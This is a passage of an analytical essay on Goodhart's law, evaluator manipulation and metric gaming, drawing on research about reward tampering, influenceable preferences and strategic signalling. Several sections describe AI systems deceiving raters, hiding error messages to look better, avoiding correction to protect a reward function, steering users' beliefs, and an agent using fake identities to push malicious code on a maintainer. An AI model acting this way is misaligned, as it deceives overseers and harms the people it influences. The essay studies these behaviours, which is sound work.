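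It is more useful to ask what the trick depended on. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes a test for programs that recommend media. The test compares what the program learned with what the same training would have taught it if its recommendations could not affect the user's later preferences. If the two differ, the program is exploiting its influence over the user. An applicant who flatters a committee member fails a similar test, because she would stop praising the member's papers if praise could not make the member like her more. The robot hand passes, because the raters already wanted a grasped object and thought they were looking at one, so the robot would have learned the same pose even if it could not alter their preferences. A program in the committee member's place would have no papers to praise, but a program that judged the robot's video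 from the same angle might well have made the same mistake as the raters.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this kind of case into mathematics. Their evaluator has fixed values but sees only part of what happens. She can't compare the true value G of two courses of events, so she compares the value she expects from what she has observed, G_obs. When she expects too much, her overestimation error is

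E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

In one example, an AI assistant can hide the error messages when it installs software. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left her system untouched or hid a failed installation. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 to her, a failed installation is worth −1, and when she sees no error, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is untouched. If an installation fails and she sees the error, she values the result at −1. If the assistant hides the error, she values the result at −0.1, which is 0.9 too high, so she prefers it to the failure she can see.

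Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training on her feedback produces behaviour that is worse than the true optimum, that behaviour must inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice some actual performance to make a good impression, or do both.

In this model, the assistant changes the evidence e in V = J(e, s) but not the evaluator's state of mind s. OpenAI also fixed the grasping task by changing e, adding thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth, and did not have to change the raters. If P4 is to cover the hand, "influencing people" can mean no more than that misleading evidence reached a person before it reached the score. The distinction between deceiving an evaluator and changing her is therefore already implicit in P4.

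### Verdicts that change while opinions stay the same

The flatterer and the robot hand both get a better verdict by improving someone's opinion of what they offer. An agent can also get a better verdict without changing that opinion.

Noggle retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow about a man called Smith who asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he is back with the police, who have talked him down and want the clinic to keep him overnight. The officer admits him. Smith has changed what the police believe, but he told the officer his plan in advance. The officer may well think Smith needs a bed no more than before, but refusing him has become much harder.

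A threat can work on a grant committee in the same way. A member who votes for a bad proposal because the applicant could damage her career still knows that the proposal is bad. Trading favours doesn't require anyone to misjudge merit either. She can fund an applicant's weak project this year in return for his support for her student's project next year, and both of them may judge both projects accurately.

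Choosing the evaluators doesn't require changing anyone's incentives. Suppose a department gets three of its admirers onto the committee, and they rate the proposals honestly. In V = J(e, s), the department has replaced J rather than changing the evidence, e, or a sitting member's state of mind, s. It may have had to influence a person, by persuading a dean to appoint them, but the dean was choosing members, not judging proposals.

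All of these are Goodharting under the broad definition, but they are less clearly cases of someone fooling a human evaluator whose judgment serves as the metric.

### Pressure and the case for bright lines

A model of medieval courts shows how pressure differs from error. Glaeser and Shleifer (2002), in *Legal Origins*, ask why England left verdicts to juries while France relied on judges under royal control. They imagine a powerful lord who has taken another man's land and can threaten or bribe whoever decides the case. Let D be the severity of the offence, measured by how much the community gains from punishing it, so that every offence above zero deserves punishment. Let A be the pressure on the jury, with threats and bribes counted together, and let w be the weight that jurors give to justice. The jury convicts only if

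D > A / w

If the pressure on the jury, A, is 6 and the weight jurors give to justice, w, is 2, the jury acquits for every offence up to severity 3. Doubling the pressure raises that threshold to 6. If jurors then cared twice as much about justice, the threshold would return to 3.

The jurors in the model know D throughout, so better evidence would not change a frightened jury's verdict. The committee choosing among 100 honest applicants, by contrast, would have picked a better project if it could have seen true quality. P2 holds for both groups, but their decisions diverge from the goal for different reasons, which need different fixes. This counts in favour of the two-phenomena view.

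In the model, a king can protect a judge from local pressure by paying him enough to outweigh it. The judge then serves the king, who may want his enemies convicted of minor offenses and his friends acquitted of serious crimes. Royal judges therefore serve the community better than juries only when local pressure is high enough. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that it was in France, where local lords were stronger than in England.

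As states grew, kings lost sight of the details of individual cases. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why rulers adopted "bright-line rules", which name a specific forbidden act, such as exceeding a speed limit, where a broader standard would forbid dangerous driving. Suppose the king can tell only whether an offence was more severe than some fixed line L, and orders his judges to convict exactly when it was. If L is above zero, the rule and the jury both let off some offences that deserve punishment, and the rule lets off fewer when

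L < A / w

When w and the line are both 2, the jury does better than the rule if A is below 4, and worse if A is above 4. The worse the line is, the more pressure it takes to justify using it.

A lord can still threaten a judge who is bound by a rule, but the rule helps because the king can check whether the judge followed it and pay him accordingly. Glaeser and Shleifer see the same logic in the detailed manuals of the United States Forest Service, whose rangers worked nearly alone and under pressure from logging interests. Their earlier paper, *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001), explains the American move from litigation to regulation in the Progressive Era on related grounds, since anyone who spends enough can subvert justice. Others have challenged Glaeser and Shleifer's medieval history, arguing that the English reforms centralized judicial power under the king. Even if that is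 right, the model shows why someone might prefer a crude rule to a well-informed jury.

Bright-line rules can still fail in both of the ways that the popular view tries to separate. When the Tudors made hanging mandatory for thefts above one shilling, juries that wanted to spare a thief valued the stolen goods at a shilling or less, even when they were worth far more. Like the police officers who recorded thefts as lost property, the jurors changed the result of a precise rule by misreporting the facts, though apparently out of mercy. Company insiders who want to take money from investors can get around the rules without anyone's help, by inventing schemes that the rules don't cover.

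### A person in the way

Someone who games or pursues a metric may also pressure people who have no part in it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge. During the challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

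The agent's task was to solve the challenge, which in AISI's tests means something like finding a protected piece of data. The maintainer judged the code but didn't decide whether the agent had succeeded. The agent wanted the code approved only as a step towards solving the challenge. A precise target therefore doesn't keep an agent from trying to manipulate people, because people may stand between it and the target.

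The evidence comes from unusual conditions. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it could not establish to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one model took 17 of the 19 such actions.

### What is left of P4

P4 is false if it means that exploiting a human verdict always involves influencing people. Someone can exploit human verdicts by gerrymandering, editing a spreadsheet or hand-picking a committee, without changing the mind of anyone who gives a verdict. A language model can also apply a vague criterion, in which case there may be no human evaluator to influence.

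Any metric that depends on a person's decision, whether precise or vague, can be gamed by influencing that person. This is the only way to game it when an outsider can't influence anything else. Most grant applicants are in this position because they can't edit the scoring spreadsheet or choose the panel members, which is probably why flattery seems so typical of vague metrics.

Vagueness also helps an evaluator hide that she has given in. A member who funds a friend's weak proposal can claim that she found it promising, but a clerk who reports ten papers when there are six has no such excuse. A bright line helps the king in Glaeser and Shleifer's model by removing this kind of excuse.

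The one-phenomenon view doesn't need the strict version of P4, but it needs another explanation for why some metrics attract flatterers and others attract people who are good at manipulating numbers. Access explains this better than vagueness does. A grant applicant has access to the committee members, a police chief to the officers who write the reports, and a plant manager to the warehouse.

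## Deceiving, changing and convincing an evaluator

An applicant with access to a committee member can mislead her about his project, but he may also be able to change what she wants from research, or convince her with good arguments that the project is better than she thought. Neither of these last two is possible with a paper count. Both bear on P2, the premise that the verdict and the goal can differ, because P2 requires the goal to stay fixed while the verdict changes. If the applicant changes both at once, it isn't obvious that he has created a difference to exploit.

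### Three ways to get from a 4 to a 9

Suppose a committee rates each project out of ten for rigour and for boldness, and counts rigour five times as heavily. A project with 3 for rigour and 9 for boldness is then worth

(5 × 3 + 9) / 6 = 4

The applicant can get a 9 by giving false evidence, which changes e in V = J(e, s). He invents a pilot study that makes the rigour look like a 9, and the committee applies its usual weights and gets (5 × 9 + 9) / 6 = 9.

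He could instead change the committee's standards, which are part of s. Over a year of dinners, he gets the members to see rigour as something for timid people, until they judge projects only by their boldness. They then see his project accurately and give it a 9.

An applicant can also raise a verdict by giving good reasons, but this requires a better project. Suppose the members rated another project's rigour at 3 because they overlooked a control experiment in an appendix. The applicant points it out, and after checking, the members raise the rigour rating to 9 and the verdict from 4 to 9. They can now judge more accurately whether the project has what they already wanted.

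| | New verdict | Worth by the old standards | Worth by the current standards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Changed standards | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 or 0 |
| Good reasons | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Only deception clearly fits Goodhart's law. The committee's standards are the same before and after the fraud, so there is one goal, and the verdict has moved away from it. The members would agree if they discovered the fraud. Good reasons move the verdict towards the goal, so giving them isn't Goodharting. When the applicant changes the committee's standards, the goal could be either the old standards or the new ones he produced. The committee is now delighted with a grant that would have appalled it before, but it had no false beliefs about the project at either time.

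Ordinary flattery is easier to classify than this suggests, and for the purposes of P2 it belongs with deception. A member who likes the applicant may give his project a 9 while caring about rigour as much as ever. He has changed her state of mind but not her standards, so the project is still worth 4 by those standards and the gap is 5. She would probably be embarrassed to learn why she gave it a 9. Many complaints about office politics describe cases like this.

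The ambiguity also disappears for a hired panel. If a foundation hired the panel to find rigorous research, the dinners have created a gap of 5, even if the panel's change of view is sincere. The difficult cases are those where evaluators judge on their own behalf, like the founder choosing her successor, a voter, or someone deciding whether a piece of advice helped her.

Even then, changing someone's standards can look a lot like giving her good reasons. The applicant might have skipped the dinners and used the committee's past grants to argue that rigorous projects had produced few discoveries and that the committee had always undervalued boldness. If the committee's weights were only a guess about what leads to discoveries, he has helped it see its goal better, but if it wanted rigour for its own sake, he has changed its goal, even though the scores would be the same in both cases.

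### Tampering with a reward or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction for machines. An agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the rule that turns a situation into a reward, or with the inputs to that rule.

The paper illustrates function tampering with an agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid whose rule mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the rule. If it visits the settings, it can change the rule itself. An agent that simply maximizes the reward it receives will make both rocks and diamonds worth +1 and collect everything. In the paper's example of input tampering, the rule is correct but depends on a limited view of the grid. The agent can add fake diamonds to that view and then walk to the goal area. The invented pilot study is like this input tampering,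 while the dinners are like tampering with the function.

Both kinds of tampering count as failures because the paper assumes a fixed intended reward function, under which diamonds stay good and rocks stay bad whatever happens to the settings. P2 therefore holds by assumption. The assumption suits a designer who knows she wants diamonds, but it helps less with a committee whose members have sincerely come to prefer rocks.

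The paper sets aside ordinary gaming, in which an agent finds a situation that the rule rewards by mistake, without interfering with the rule or the evidence. An applicant who splits one real study into five real papers does something similar. But the paper also describes input tampering as a special kind of gaming, which is roughly how the one-phenomenon view would treat fraud.

If an agent can change its reward function, its designer has to decide which version to use to evaluate its behaviour. One option is the version in force when the agent acts. An agent that evaluates all future outcomes with its current reward function gains nothing directly from making a later one more generous. But if it also foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A variant that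 plans as though its reward function will never change doesn't resist correction and ends up gathering diamonds, but it can't plan ahead for corrections.

Another yardstick is the function the user intends, which the agent infers from what the user says and does. The agent never observes this function, so the designer has to specify in advance how people's behaviour reveals it. If she gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

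A designer could also use the reward function that would have been in place if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent can't gain by corrupting this function, because the corruption wouldn't have happened under that policy. But the agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

For the committee, these yardsticks are the standards the members hold on the day, the standards they would hold if they understood themselves perfectly, and the standards they would have held if the applicant had stayed at home. Judging the project by the third set removes any benefit he gained from the dinners, but it also discounts anything worthwhile he taught the members.

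One of the paper's remedies for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its own lens may still keep track of the real diamonds, because it might uncover the lens later. Similarly, a committee that could read minds might score what each applicant privately believes about his project. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, since the agent could otherwise earn reward from misinterpreted beliefs.

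### Reward functions that the system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that people's wants stay fixed. In its model, a person's reward function depends on her cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ is close to s in J(e, s). The same action can earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the AI system can change θ.

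Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. As a believer, he would value being left alone at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the total value Bob assigns to the steps, judging each step by the values he holds at the time. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at first, then 100 twice, for a total of 100, so the system converts him. If it planned only two steps ahead, it would leave him alone, because that would earn 20 and converting him would earn 0. Similarly, a department that applies for grants every year has more to gain from trying to change a committee's standards than somebody who applies once, because it can benefit from the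 change in later rounds.

Those three steps of conspiracies are worth −300 by the standards Bob began with and 300 by the standards he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for judging such cases and find a weakness in each.

| Yardstick | Whose standards judge the outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to change her early and collect the reward later |
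| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so it can pay to change her even in a single step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can lock her into them, or even push her away from them |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and some bad influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
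| Myopic | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, as clickbait does, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| Unanimous | Every set she could come to have, each of which must like the result at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

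Training language models on people's after-the-fact comparisons of answers resembles using the final yardstick, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that it can therefore reward flattery and hiding information.

The claim that the dinners opened a gap of 5 relies on the initial yardstick. Changing the person can't change this yardstick, but that doesn't make it safe. If Bob had started out as a believer, the system would have kept him one, and it would have converted him back if he ever recovered. The initial yardstick also doesn't reliably stop a system from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he becomes.

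Carroll and colleagues also argue that rewards and transitions alone can't determine which of a person's changing preferences an AI should be judged by. In one example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Her case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and the original Bob. A rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so it must get one of them wrong. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can elicit everything relevant in practice.

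This is awkward for the one-phenomenon view, because the gap it relies on, between verdict and goal, doesn't distinguish corrupting a committee from educating it. A defender can still say which case involved Goodharting once someone has chosen the standards, but Goodhart's law doesn't help choose them.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimous yardstick. It would rule out the dinners, because the old committee objects to the result, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. They conclude that there may be no definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

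Real feedback is harder to classify than these examples. If a member starts to score bold projects higher, her scores don't show whether she has learned something about such projects or changed her standards. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about methods that infer a reward function from people's choices, because these methods pick up beliefs, passing moods and biases along with preferences.

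### Verdicts that seem to have no goal behind them

P2 faces a different problem if there is no goal beyond the verdict. Suppose a coat is stylish because the editors of fashion magazines treat it as stylish. Their verdict can't be mistaken, so there is never a gap between the verdict and what is actually stylish. A designer who charms the editors gains status, but he can't have Goodharted. This looks like social value extraction without Goodharting, which would be a counterexample to the one-phenomenon view.

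I don't think it works, because an extractor must also have failed to produce what the reward is for. If style consists of nothing but the editors' approval, a designer who wins their approval has produced what the reward is for, so he hasn't extracted anything. Someone who feels that he cheated must have a further goal in mind, such as that editors should respond to the coat rather than to the designer. Given that goal, there is again a gap between winning approval and producing what the approval is for.

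Even in matters of taste, an evaluator's verdict can often differ from her actual reaction. A critic who thinks a restaurant deserves a 4, but prints a 9 because the owner is her friend, has published a false report of her own reaction. We can see this without appealing to any fact about the food beyond her palate. If the owner had instead spent years teaching her to love his kind of cooking, her case would be like that of the committee that came to prefer boldness.

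Prestige is more complicated because it is partly self-fulfilling. A university has prestige if enough people admire it or expect others to, so people can't collectively be wrong about its prestige. But students treat prestige as a sign of good teaching, and employers treat it as a sign of able graduates, and it can be a very poor sign of either. However, a university that persuades everyone it is excellent will attract excellent students, which makes the belief partly true.

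A more general doubt is that a goal, when examined closely, often turns out to be a proxy for another goal. A foundation that counts papers as a sign of good research may want good research only for the sake of discoveries, and discoveries only for what they do for people's lives, and it may be unable to say what that amounts to. Someone who writes down a "true goal" next to a proxy may have written down two proxies, one better than the other. If this regress never ends, there is no final goal for a verdict to diverge from.

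But we can compare two links in this chain without reaching its end. The department that pursued a higher paper count lost something even if nobody can define good research. Neth makes this more precise with a model in which several features of the world matter, resources are limited, and the proxy covers only some of the features. In this model, maximizing the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because each cut frees resources for the features the proxy covers.

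Whether this is bad depends on what matters. Neth's condition, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. For the department, this means that no number of papers could make up for research of no significance at all. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a number for the value of research, and the ranking can leave some pairs of states unranked. Most committees could agree to that much, even if their members want different things.

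So the regress doesn't refute P2, but it limits what defenders of the one-phenomenon view can claim. Anyone who makes an accusation of Goodharting has to specify the goal they mean, and someone with a different goal can reasonably reject the accusation.

### Value capture

Neth's model holds the true standard fixed, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) is interested in what happens when it changes. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says value capture happens when a setting offers people a simplified, typically quantified version of their values and "the simplified version takes over".

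Nguyen's article *Value capture* opens with a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. The trip may have been a success by step count, but it presumably went badly by whatever they used to want from a holiday.

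Nguyen objects to value capture whichever of these is right. He argues that people normally keep adjusting their values in light of their own experience, but in value capture they outsource this work, so that "we buy our values off the rack". In a talk abstract published by Ohio State University, he adds that the metrics usually serve someone else's interests, such as a large institution's interest in bureaucratic management. On this account, John and Shelley have lost something even if their step counts now satisfy them completely.

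Neth argues that distortion alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, which at first reads like a reply to Nguyen. A proxy leaves things out by definition, and people use proxies because the full set of values is too complicated to measure. But Neth agrees that value capture is often bad, and offers what he calls a "decision-theoretic vindication" of the worry. He explains that pursuing the proxy eventually makes things worse.

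In one of his examples, value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 has a total of 6. If he can measure only happiness and pursues it as far as possible, he reaches x = 4.25 and y = 0, and his total falls to 4.25. If he had started at x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, the same pursuit would have raised his total slightly, so following a proxy isn't always a mistake.

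If he stops caring about beauty on the way, then by his new standard he has improved from 3 to 4.25. He has fallen from 6 to 4.25 only by his old standard. Neth explains why value capture is bad by the values a person used to have, while Nguyen explains what may be wrong with it even after nobody holds those values. The two accounts are compatible, but only Neth's loss looks like Goodharting. Nguyen's is a loss of control over how one's values develop, which could occur without any gap by one's current standards.

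The same thing could happen to a grant committee. If applicants keep interpreting "promising" as "likely to be highly cited", the members may start to think of promise that way, even though no applicant meant to change the committee's values. Anyone who considers this a harmless simplification would need to explain why the committee should trust a definition it never examined.

### Whether manipulating an evaluator is a separate wrong

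There is also a moral objection to treating social value extraction as simply Goodharting. Unlike a paper count, a committee member can be wronged, and an applicant who manipulates her seems to wrong her in addition to any effect he has on the allocation of grants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces manipulation with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and isn't willing to use force. He might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about preferring Y, or put her in an emotional state that makes X seem more appropriate than it is. In an older version of the entry, he might also point out that Y will make her look less worthy to her friends.

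Exaggeration gives Tonya false evidence, while charm and guilt act on her state of mind, so manipulation can raise a verdict in more than one way. Noggle starts from the idea that manipulation gets a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. Irving's reasons would have done that too, if they had worked, so a definition must also separate manipulation from argument. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and observes that it seems morally problematic in ways that rational persuasion does not.

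A defender of the one-phenomenon view can accept all of this and hold that manipulation is a worse instance of the same phenomenon. Stealing from a friend and stealing from a stranger are both theft, even though stealing from a friend also betrays him. Similarly, the paper-slicer wrongs better applicants by taking money that would have gone to them. The flatterer does the same, and also wrongs the committee member.

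That reply is right about the mechanism, but "worse instance" isn't quite accurate, because the wrong to the evaluator doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The robot hand Goodharted, but it is hard to say that it wronged its raters. Suppose, on the other hand, that the applicant whose control experiment the committee overlooked gives up on explaining the appendix and charms the members into a 9. He has manipulated them without Goodharting, because his project really is worth a 9 and he has closed a gap of 5 rather than opened one.

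Whether an act is manipulative is therefore a separate question from whether it is Goodharting, and the distinction affects what a committee should forbid. A committee that cared only about the gap would not object to the charming applicant. But its members might reasonably object to how he treated them, and they might not want to reward the next applicant who tries the same thing with a worse project.

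The moral question may also help with the committee that came to prefer boldness. We could trust its new standards unless the applicant produced them by manipulation. The gap would then be 5 if he used the dinners to wear the members down, and 0 if he convinced them with evidence from past grants. Bypassing someone's reason, tricking her and pressuring her all describe how an influence works, and people can often recognize them without already knowing which standards are correct, so this test isn't circular.

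But this creates a problem for the one-phenomenon view. Whether the applicant Goodharted would now depend on whether he manipulated the committee, and people disagree about where charm or pressure becomes manipulation. With a paper count, anyone can see that five papers sliced from one study are still one study, without first deciding whether the applicant acted fairly.

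## Evaluators who notice gaming and respond

P1 is the premise that every metric acts as a rule from evidence to verdict. The obvious objection is that a human evaluator can notice gaming and respond to it. A committee member who realizes that an applicant is flattering her can trust her good opinion of him less, ask him harder questions, or look for different qualities next year. A publication count doesn't adjust to gaming, so five papers from one study count as five until someone rewrites the rule.

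A defender of P1 can reply that the evaluator's suspicions are part of her state of mind, s, in V = J(e, s), so J hasn't changed, but this saves only the nearly trivial version of P1. The objection matters only if responding to gaming lets her achieve something a formula can't. Suppose she responds as well as anyone could. She knows how much applicants inflate their proposals on average and discounts accordingly. Does she escape Goodhart's law?

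### Discounting correctly and still losing information

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can push above it. An observer sees only the resulting action, which depends on both.

A simplified version works as follows. An applicant's quality is q, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across applicants. The committee sees a signal x, the impression his proposal makes, and puts a weight b on it. Each point of verdict is worth k to him, where k has variance v and is independent of quality. An extra point of signal brings him b points of verdict, so it is worth bk. A little inflation is easy and each further point is harder, so inflating by z costs him z²/2. The last bit then costs z per point, and he stops when z = bk. The signal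 is therefore

x = q + bk

*Muddled Information* models people who differ in how hard it is for them to inflate a signal. Frankel and Kartik's follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), shows that people can behave the same way when they differ instead in how much they gain from inflating it.

The committee's best weight is the one a statistician would find by regressing quality on the signal. The weight determines how much applicants inflate, and their inflation determines how much weight the signal deserves, so b appears on both sides of the equation:

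b = 1 / (1 + b²v)

If v = 0, the weight is 1. Every applicant gains the same amount from a good verdict, so they all inflate equally. The committee subtracts the inflation and sees everyone's quality exactly, so the applicants' effort is wasted. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about test preparation, which is harmful in their model because some students have better access to it than others.

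The weight falls to about 0.59 if v = 2 and to about 0.39 if v = 10. If v = 2 and the average k is 3, the average applicant inflates by 0.59 × 3, or 1.77. Ann has a quality of 1 and an average k, so she sends a signal of 2.77. Ben has a quality of 0, but his k is 4.7 because his job depends on the grant, so he also sends a signal of 2.77. The committee subtracts 1.77 from each signal and multiplies the result by 0.59, which gives both applicants a rating of 0.59, too low for Ann and too high for Ben.

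The committee's reasoning is correct, since 0.59 is the best estimate of quality among all applicants who send a signal of 2.77. Noticing the gaming has removed the bias from its estimates, but the committee still cannot tell Ann from Ben. Its expected squared error is 0.41, where 0 would mean seeing quality perfectly and 1 would mean ignoring the proposals.

The committee's correction for inflation also hurts honest applicants. If Carol has a quality of 0 and refuses to inflate her signal, the committee still subtracts 1.77 from it, and she gets −1.04. An applicant of the same quality who inflated by the usual amount would get 0, so Carol can avoid the penalty only by inflating too.

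Frankel and Kartik find that, in general, when stakes are higher, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. In the simplified model, doubling what everybody gains from a good verdict quadruples v. If v rises from 2 to 8, the committee's weight falls from 0.59 to about 0.42. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For example, if a second foundation starts to use the same committee's ratings, applicants have more reason to inflate, and the first foundation may choose worse projects.

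Applicants can also buy help. Barron and Powell, in *Markets for Rhetorical Services*, model a client who privately knows how persuasive she is and an agency that sells her help with persuasion. They find that if the agency can design its service freely, communication breaks down completely under some conditions, so even an audience that understands what the agency does may learn nothing. This can hurt both the client and her audience.

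### The equations don't mention people

The equation for b is the same whether or not the evaluator is a person. Frankel and Kartik apply their model to search engines that rank websites, online shops that rank products by reviews, colleges that admit students by test score, and firms that assign important tasks to employees. They build on a framework from Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel's 1996 work on favouritism in firms. The same mathematics therefore covers a firm that gets its information through someone with favourites and a search engine that gets its information from somebody's website. This is good evidence for the one-phenomenon view, although a model can leave out whatever makes two cases different.

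The objection to P1 also compares a person who responds to gaming with a formula that nobody maintains, but most important formulas have people who maintain them. Suppose an army rejects recruits whose hearts beat too fast, and reluctant recruits take stimulants before the examination. Heart rate is a very precise metric, but the army can still respond to the gaming by holding suspected cheaters overnight until the drug wears off.

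One can describe all of these as selection games. Someone chooses among candidates who have a stake in the choice and can change how they appear to her. She looks for signs of what she wants, while they try to work out which signs she uses. She may then hide her intentions so that they can't prepare. On this description, Goodharting is the normal result of selecting anything that can adapt, and it doesn't require intelligence. Rye, for example, began as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat, so over many generations the rye came to look more like wheat.

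A similar contest occurs over benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare language models. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If she publishes a fixed set of them, a developer has no reason to prepare for the rest. If she instead draws a hidden task at random, he has to prepare for any task he thinks might come up. But he learns what is in the pool if she keeps drawing from it. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, she reveals ten each round, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter. Truong and colleagues' upper limit on her loss then reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. She can recover if she keeps adding new tasks. Although her metric is a test score, she is still a player in the objection's sense.

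Responding isn't always an improvement, either. Suppose that v = 10 and a committee resets its weight every year to whatever would have worked best on last year's proposals. It starts by taking proposals at face value, so b = 1. Applicants inflate so much that their signals are nearly worthless, and the committee cuts the weight to 0.09. Applicants then gain little by inflating, so the next proposals are almost honest, and the committee raises the weight to 0.92. This leads applicants to inflate heavily again. The weight ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11 instead of settling at 0.39. In the high-weight years, the committee's expected squared error is about 6, compared with 1 if it ignored the proposals. With v = 2, the swings gradually die out. A real committee would probably notice the cycle, but something similar may happen in organizations that swing between trusting their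 staff and auditing everything.

### Committing to a lower weight

So far the evaluator has always used the weight that best suits the proposals she receives. Frankel and Kartik's follow-up compares her with an evaluator who announces a weight in advance and keeps to it. They find that she should commit to a lower weight than she would otherwise settle on, and so rely on the data less than their accuracy would justify.

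In the simplified model, the expected squared error from announcing a weight b is

(1 − b)² + b⁴v

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding inflation. The weight that minimizes their sum solves b = 1/(1 + 2b²v). This is the earlier equation with v doubled, so the committed evaluator acts as though applicants' gains varied twice as much as they do.

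| Variance of gains, v | Responsive weight | Error | Committed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

This is because the evaluator is already using the proposals as well as she can at the responsive weight, so lowering it slightly makes her use of them only negligibly worse. But applicants inflate less as soon as the weight falls, which makes their signals more informative. The loss from using the proposals less well becomes significant only when she lowers the weight further.

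The promise is hard to keep. When v = 2 and the committee has announced a weight of 0.50, the proposals that arrive are less distorted by inflation than usual, and the best weight to give them would be 0.67. A member who wants to fund the best projects this year therefore has a reason to go back on the announcement. If applicants expect her to, they will inflate more, and she loses the benefit of the announcement.

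A written formula commits the committee to a value of b before the applications arrive, and outsiders can check that the committee used it, whereas a person who reads the proposals decides b as she reads, and nobody else can see what she decided. In the simplified model, though, commitment helps only modestly, cutting the error by less than a tenth when v = 2. Frankel and Kartik show that the benefit can be much larger when people's quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. For some parameter values, a responsive evaluator is barely more accurate than one who ignores the data, while a committed one is almost perfectly accurate.

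Commitment also saves applicants time. Lowering the weight from 0.59 to 0.50 reduces the average time they waste on inflation by about 28%, because that time is proportional to the square of the weight. An evaluator who cared about this waste would lower the weight further.

But whether evaluators can commit doesn't depend simply on whether they use a formula or human judgment. An owner who refits a ranking formula every night hasn't committed to any version of it. Competition can also prevent commitment. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage against its rivals, even though banks might lend more accurately if they all did so.

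People can restrict their own choices by limiting what they see. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), an intermediary gathers the data and passes on only a score. The decision-maker prefers some such scores to seeing all the data, because they ease his commitment problem. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that a decision-maker can learn more from somebody by limiting what she herself observes. In a large class of situations where she has two options, this works as well as full commitment. A committee could do something similar by having its staff summarize the proposals and leave out the polished prose. The members would still judge the summaries, but the original prose couldn't sway them.

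### When the ability to game is worth something

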